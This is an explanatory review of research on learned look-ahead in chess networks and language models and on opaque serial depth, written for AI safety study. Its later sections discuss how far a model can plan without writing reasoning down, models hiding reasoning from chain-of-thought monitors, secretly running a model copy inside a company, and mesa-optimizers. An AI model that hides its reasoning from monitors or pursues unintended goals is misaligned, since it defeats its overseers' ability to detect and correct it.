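Researchers have looked most closely at Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines how the network chooses a move in a single forward pass, with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is a token, and there is no causal mask. No token stands for a future position, so the network has to store anything it computes about later positions in the vectors for the current board's squares.

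Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They kept 22,500 that a much smaller network failed and Leela solved. In the simplest of these, the first half-move is the winning move, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up. They report three kinds of evidence that the network computes the third half-move before it chooses the first:

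- **Patching.** They made a small change to the board, such as moving one piece, that turned the winning move into a bad one. They then replaced the vector of a single square with its counterpart from the changed board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third half-move lands lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take it from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, the figure was 0.55.
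- **Ablation.** A head in layer 12 often copies information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. Setting this one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third landing square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.
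- **Probing.** A simple probe predicted where the third half-move lands with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

The interventions changed the output, so the network does use this information, but the puzzles were chosen to make that use visible. Jenner and colleagues dropped every puzzle where the small network gave the opponent's reply a probability below 50%, which removes most of the difficulty that an opponent adds. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first two half-moves land on the same square, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were much weaker in the other 17%. They also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play.

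*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Probes could still find the seventh, though with low accuracy, and Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead near there. Cruz calls this seven moves ahead, but the seventh half-move is only the player's third move after the current one.

The effects depended heavily on the pattern of captures. For the fifth half-move, they were strong when the opponent's fourth half-move landed on the same square as the third, and weak when the fifth captured on the square where the fourth had landed. The head in layer 12 seems to respond to the same patterns at different points in a line, and it may copy directly from the fifth half-move's landing square to the first's.

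Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Damaging the square of the third half-move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, so the network weighs more than one line. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a newer Leela network. The researchers broke the network's computation into small components and listed the 100 with the most influence on each of the two most likely moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move, which suggests that it assesses candidate moves largely in parallel.

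### How far the look-ahead reaches

A forced mate in $N$ takes $2N-1$ half-moves, so mate puzzles directly measure how far ahead a network can look. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested the same type of 15-layer Leela network as Lin and colleagues. The network chose each of the player's moves in a fresh forward pass, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

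| Mate in | Half-moves to mate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column divides each score by the one above it. These figures are rough because they assume that a mate in five, once the right first move has been played, is about as hard as the mates in four in the test.

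Accuracy declines gradually, whereas in Xu and colleagues' star graphs, a model that had learned one length almost always failed when trained on the next. A search with a fixed depth would make accuracy drop abruptly, so the results look more like a search that follows some lines further than others, or an evaluation that becomes less reliable as the mate gets further away.

The network's 15 layers don't limit its performance either. About 2,000 steps of self-play training raised its score on mates in four from 77% to 81%. Before this training, the right move was the network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

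### How the chosen move changes across layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which moves the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if it stopped early, by removing the contributions of all layers after a given one. They then had the truncated networks play in a tournament. The table gives their Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points against them.

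| Last layer used | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Half of the final rating comes from the last three layers. This may understate the earlier layers' contribution, because training never required their vectors to produce a good move directly. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead mostly in the middle layers, and it may become usable only after the head in layer 12 moves it.

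The preferred move sometimes gets worse in later layers. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right move but the full network didn't. The full network solved 23,601 comparable puzzles. Almost half of the "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate. The network still represented the look-ahead, since a probe could find the third half-move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles. In 63% of cases, the right move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step, which then overrode it.

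The replacement was usually a quiet, safe move instead of a sacrifice or a check. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the vectors in layer 13 to make the network less concerned with the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its score rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. They also ran the search that generates the network's training targets and found that it would have favoured the right move in nearly every forgotten puzzle. The fault therefore lies in what the network learned, probably a preference for safety that works in most positions.

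### Playing strength and depth

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict how the strong chess program Stockfish would rate a move's chance of winning. They ran the network on every legal move and played the one with the highest prediction. Their largest model, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, but 2299 against other programs.

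To test the effect of depth, they trained smaller networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that depth helps up to about 16 layers. The evidence that 16 layers are better than 8 is weak, since the gap is 1.8 percentage points and they used 1,000 puzzles for such comparisons. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The deeper networks were also narrower, because the parameter count was fixed. The flat part of the table therefore doesn't rule out that extra layers can extend the look-ahead, but it gives no evidence that the trained networks used them that way.

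*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) varied the playing strength of an eight-layer network by changing its rating setting. At higher ratings, the attention heads that matter most for knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) are in deeper layers. This is evidence that stronger play uses later layers, but not that it looks further ahead, because a fork leads to a capture two half-moves later.

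### Shallow search or evaluation

The case for search rests on the interventions. Damaging the square of a future move changes the current choice, and the effects follow the line of play. A network that only evaluated the present position would not need to store where a rook will land two half-moves later. But Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network may recall the follow-up to a familiar sacrifice without working through the moves.

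Several results are hard to explain by search. Lin and colleagues describe a position with a checkmate in one move, to which the network gave a probability of only 29%. Removing a pawn irrelevant to the mate raised this to 92%. A search of a single half-move would have found the mate with or without the pawn. Such misses are rare, since Miłosz and colleagues report 99.9% accuracy on mates in one, but they suggest that a available mate is only one of several factors in the network's choice of move.

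In one example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the network finds the only move that reaches a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, and evaluates the position as drawn. A shallow search can't establish this, because the draw only becomes clear after very many moves.

Better tactics also don't always make a stronger player. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their network on puzzles alone, it solved 96.8% of a set of 100,000, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by about 260 points. Judging ordinary positions evidently matters more in whole games than finding forced wins.

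Ruoss and colleagues found that Leela's network solved more puzzles when they added search outside it. The network solved 88.6% when it chose moves directly. When they instead tried every legal move and used the network to evaluate each resulting position, it solved 95.9%, so one half-move of search fixed almost two thirds of the failures. A full tree search with 400 simulations per move solved 99.6%.

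These networks most likely mainly evaluate positions, and the evaluation includes a short look-ahead along a few forcing lines. The results don't show how many layers each half-move takes. Even a mate in five is only nine half-moves long, so 15 layers would be enough at one half-move per layer, and these experiments can be explained without the look-ahead distance doubling at each layer.

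## How far ahead a deployed language model can plan in one forward pass

Language models usually have more layers than the 15-layer chess networks. Many developers publish their models' layer counts, so we can work out how far ahead each search method would reach in a real model.

Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers. If layer 1 pairs up the ends of each edge in the prompt and each of the next $r$ layers does one lookup, the methods described earlier cover the following distances on a chain: $r$ steps from one end, $2r$ from both ends, $r(r+1)/2$ with pointers that grow by one step per layer, and $2^r - 1$ with pointer doubling.

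With $r = 63$, the four methods reach 63, 126, 2,016 and about $9 \times 10^{18}$ steps. No prompt could list a chain of $9 \times 10^{18}$ steps. At three tokens per edge, a 128,000-token prompt has room for about 42,700 edges. Doubling could follow a chain of that length in 17 layers if the order of the edges lets every position read the ones it needs, so prompt length would limit doubling long before the number of layers did.

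### Layers that do other work

A 64-layer language model can't use all its layers for search, because it also has to join word fragments into words and turn its result into scores for the next token. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined how the layers divide this work, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on ten word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed.

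Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it little but affected the next token about as much. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the scores for the next token largely independently of one another. In a chain of dependent lookups, each layer would instead have to use the result of the one before.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured this change in behaviour in the Qwen2.5 models. One of their measures compares the direction of what a layer adds with that of the vector it adds to. The layer erases information if the two point in opposite directions and strengthens what is already there if they point the same way. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average switches from erasing to strengthening after 44 to 47 of the 64 layers, depending on the test questions.

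Two other measures use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the vector at an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict there. By these measures, the change in Qwen2.5-32B comes after 58 to 62 layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are also unstable. For one 28-layer model, the same measure gave layer 20 on common-sense questions, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition maths.

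The table uses the lowest of these estimates, 44 layers. Neither study counts the layers that only read the input, so the last row assumes eight of them, including the layer that pairs up the edges.

| Layers available in Qwen2.5-32B | One step per layer, from one end | One step per layer, from both ends | Pointers that grow by one step per layer | Pointer doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 63 | 126 | 2,016 | $9 \times 10^{18}$ |
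| 1 to 44 | 43 | 86 | 946 | $9 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 9 to 44 | 36 | 72 | 666 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ |

The subtraction removes more than 40% of the reach of one-step-per-layer search, but it makes no practical difference to doubling.

Measured planning horizons are much shorter than any of these. On Xu and colleagues' star graphs, this same model learned branches of up to four nodes and GPT-5.4 reached seven, so something other than depth limits these models.

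The curriculum result raises the opposite question of whether the model had enough layers. In Qwen2.5 models with 28 layers, the change from erasing to strengthening often comes after 17 layers. If Qwen3-0.6B, which also has 28 layers, had only 17 available, growing pointers would cover 136 steps from one end, about half of the 256 it managed. It must have searched from both ends, joined longer stretches or also used later layers. Using later layers is plausible, because training on a task can change which layers a model uses.

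### Whether longer chains use more layers

If a model resolves a chain one step at a time, it should use more of its layers on longer chains. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this on questions with more hops or on harder maths problems. Hu and colleagues found none either, and they found that models trained to reason in long chains of thought didn't use more of their depth than the models they came from.

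*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reached a partly different conclusion with a more controlled test. The models read short stories about families and then completed a sentence with one word. In one story, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the models had to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". Each story chained together two to ten relations.

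In all the pretrained models, the logit lens began to show family words about two thirds of the way through the layers. In some larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right word appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Models generally started to move information between tokens at an earlier layer when the story was longer.

Curth and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies missed these differences because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. Another possible reason is that the score Csordás and colleagues compared across numbers of hops measures only how skipping a layer affects later tokens, so it would capture little of a search done entirely at the last token of the question.

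Curth and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the task by adjusting all their weights, and others by adding small corrections to the attention matrices only. The fully retrained models used many more layers to combine information, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The models with only attention corrections kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. A deployed model has to keep its other skills, so it probably can't devote as many layers to search as a network trained only for that purpose.

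Both kinds of fine-tuned model also combined relations at earlier tokens, before the final question named the two people. This resembles path merging but is easier, because with only 14 possible answers, a combined relation takes up little space in a vector, and combining ten relations doesn't have to take ten layers.

A correct answer can also appear in a model's middle layers and be gone by the last one. In the middle layers of Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 40 layers, the logit lens gave the right word for up to half of the ten-relation stories. At the last layer, it gave the right word for 10%, and the top prediction was often a run of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for this model. A test of only the output can therefore underestimate what the layers have computed.

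### Opaque serial depth

Layer counts are harder to compare across architectures because designers can divide the same arithmetic into layers in different ways. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem and is meant to estimate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

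Opaque serial depth is defined by representing the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Some points in the circuit are interpretable to people, and for a standard language model these are its input and output tokens. The depth is the length of the longest path between interpretable points that passes through no other interpretable point. Because many circuits compute the same function, the definition uses the one whose longest such path is shortest, among circuits of size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a large enough lookup table could make any network look shallow.

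Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any valid circuit is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. A circuit can add $n$ numbers in $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. A sum of four products therefore has depth 3, with one step for the multiplications and two for the additions.

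In Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the Google models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, a layer that attends to 512 tokens has depth 169. Attention accounts for 71, the feed-forward step for 28, four rescalings of the vectors for 68, and two additions to the residual stream for the remaining 2. Four of the 26 layers attend to the whole text and are slightly deeper.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Depth per layer |
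|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it can do at most 62 dependent lookups in a row. These bounds don't mean that it can search 11,662 steps ahead, because an attention head needs dozens of these operations for a single lookup, in which it forms a query, compares it with the keys and copies the result. The rescalings also add depth without looking anything up.

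The bound doesn't limit the search to 62 edges, because one lookup can cover many edges if other positions have already joined them. Switching from searching one step per layer to doubling would greatly extend the horizon without adding layers or changing the opaque serial depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a network of limited depth should struggle to plan much within a forward pass. They cite the proof that planning is P-complete when actions have random outcomes. This is the same obstacle as in games against an opponent, and it doesn't apply to finding a path in a listed graph.

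### Mixture-of-experts models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models have lower opaque serial depth. Each layer of these models contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Designers can increase the number of parameters by adding experts side by side, which barely lengthens the longest path of computation.

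The evidence is one comparison, in which an automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts design has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which accounts for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The calculation also used a text of 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts design and 128,000 for Gemma, though this matters little because depth grows only with the logarithm of text length.

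Mixture-of-experts models don't always have a smaller bound than dense models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculator and reports bounds of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model and 13,750 for the dense 31-billion-parameter one.

### What counts as interpretable

The upper bound can depend far more on which intermediate states count as interpretable than on the architecture of each layer. DiffusionGemma, the model that Engels and colleagues studied, starts from a block of random tokens and refines the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes along tokens, as well as vectors that people can't read directly. Counting those intermediate states as opaque gives an upper bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. Counting them as interpretable lowers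 it to 23,571.

To see which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues replaced each vector with one built from the eight most likely tokens at that position. The model did as well as before on their benchmarks. Those tokens were not always easy to interpret, but performance also held up when the researchers kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, and most of the remaining tokens were guesses at nearby parts of the final text.

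Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, prefer a rule that a company can apply before training a model. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under their rule, an output counts as interpretable if three conditions hold:

- The model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as text.
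- Later changes haven't added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Under the rule, a chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as interpretable, while DiffusionGemma's vectors do not, regardless of what Engels and colleagues found in them. The rule therefore depends on how a model was built and can't show whether people can follow its reasoning.

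Sheffield and colleagues also allow a single operation to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they cap the circuit at $10^{26}$ operations. This lets a circuit combine a multiplication, an addition and a threshold into one step, so their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

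$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

Qwen2.5-32B has vectors of length 5,120, so on a 128,000-token text the formula gives $64 \times 86 = 5{,}504$. The definitions differ by a factor of two, which is another reason not to interpret these numbers as counts of reasoning steps.

The measure is more useful for spotting changes in model design. Running a model's layers $k$ times before each token multiplies its depth by $k$. Feeding its own vectors back to its first layer for 1,000 steps, instead of writing tokens, multiplies its depth by 1,000. By comparison, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of standard models would double only every three to four years if current trends continue.

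DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unusually high depth, for example, is misleading because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, which add about 12,200 to the depth across all layers. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these procedures a flaw in their definition of depth.

Sheffield and colleagues note that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and that some reports suggest the model runs its layers in a loop. It is unclear why monitoring became harder. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Twice the depth would let a model that searches one step per layer look twice as far ahead, but a model that had learned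 to double its search distance with each layer would gain far more reach than it could use.

### Tests without written steps

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt would have to be for the theorem on composing functions in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* to apply to real models. The number of tokens required has more than $10^{34}$ digits for Qwen2.5-7B and more than $10^{77}$ digits for Qwen2.5-32B. The theorem, which is separate from opaque serial depth, therefore doesn't limit what these models can compute on any prompt that could exist.

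Performance without written steps still falls as problems get longer. Kurtulush tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B on several benchmarks, with and without a chain of thought. Without one, the models had at most 32 tokens to answer a GSM8K problem. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, grouped by the number of calculations in the reference solution:

| Calculations | Problems | Correct without a chain of thought | Correct with one |
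|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7% | 93% |

The model did as well on problems with two or three calculations as on those with one, but much worse on longer problems. This drop occurs close to the four-step limit that Xu and colleagues found for the same model, though the match may be a coincidence. Longer problems are also harder to read, and each calculation can take several layers. The 7% in the last row corresponds to a single problem.

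Some questions don't need many steps. On two sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, writing out reasoning improved scores by less than five percentage points. Kurtulush points out that the models may have seen some of these questions during training.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *Think Fast* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of the longest tasks frontier models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long the tasks take people. Sheffield and colleagues call such tests valuable but hard to standardise. A model may score below its ability because its training did not encourage it to work hard on an immediate answer, while heavy fine-tuning before the test may teach it a new ability.

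### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning on ordinary text comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote any of the second line, its internal vectors already represented "rabbit" and "habit".

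When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the chosen end word influenced the words the model wrote before it.

The number of words between a plan and its result is a poor measure of lookahead. A model that picks a rhyme for "grab it" before writing the next line is planning several words ahead, but it doesn't need several steps of search to do so. It can recall words that rhyme with "grab it" and fit with a carrot, consider many of them in parallel, and then choose each word leading to the rhyme in a fresh forward pass. In a star graph, by contrast, the network can't identify the right exit until it has followed the whole branch.

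The result also shows that a model can keep a plan without writing it in its output. The tokens of the second line can attend to the line break, so each new forward pass can use the target the model chose there.

### Whether long plans must appear in writing

Supervising AI systems by reading their chains of thought relies on an argument that Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to make precise. In a transformer, information can move from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but it can get from the last layer back to the first only through a token that the model writes. A 1,000-token answer therefore contains no hidden chain of computation longer than one forward pass, and if a task requires a longer chain, the model has to write some of the intermediate results in the text.

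Without a chain of thought, models trained in the usual way look only a few steps ahead, and their scores collapse on longer maths problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought to solve a task struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Sheffield and colleagues expect that many of the most worrying tasks, such as secretly running a copy of a model inside a company, would require developing and revising a strategy over many steps, though they accept that some harmful actions would not.

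But a model can sometimes produce a long plan with a hidden computation short enough for one forward pass. Following a listed chain for 100 steps takes eight layers with doubling. A model may also have stored the result of a search in its weights, as Wang and colleagues' one-layer networks did for graphs they had memorised.

Most real situations have too many states for a model to plan by doubling, but an AI agent's prompt can contain a long list of connected items, such as a program's files and the functions that call one another. The argument for written reasoning is weaker for finding a route through such a list than for planning when other people respond to each move.

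Training can also change how far ahead a model can plan without changing its architecture. Qwen3-0.6B had the same number of layers, and so the same opaque serial depth, before and after the curriculum extended its lookahead to 256. Sheffield and colleagues say that training a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass doesn't raise its opaque serial depth. They recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought.

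Finally, reasoning that a model has to write down may still be hard to read. Depth limits how much a model can compute between tokens, but it doesn't ensure that those tokens describe the computation accurately or clearly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, could make chains of thought less interpretable.

### Searching for a goal of its own

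A related worry is that training could produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal its developers didn't intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. The experiments on graphs and chess show that a network can learn the search part.

In the graph experiments, the goal was in the prompt, and in chess the rules set it. Each network also searched within one narrow kind of problem. None of these studies found a network that applied a general search procedure to a goal it had learned in training.

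A short horizon would make such a search less capable, but it wouldn't rule one out. A single half-move of search helped Leela's network a great deal because the network could evaluate the resulting positions. A language model might similarly compare a few possible actions using a learned estimate of their long-term results. That would take little depth, and the estimate, rather than the search, would account for distant consequences.

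A model could do a longer search in its chain of thought, where a monitor might see it. Training that penalises long chains of thought works against this by rewarding the model for doing more in each forward pass. In a small example of this, Xu and colleagues removed written steps one at a time, and their small transformer doubled its search depth on two-branch graphs.
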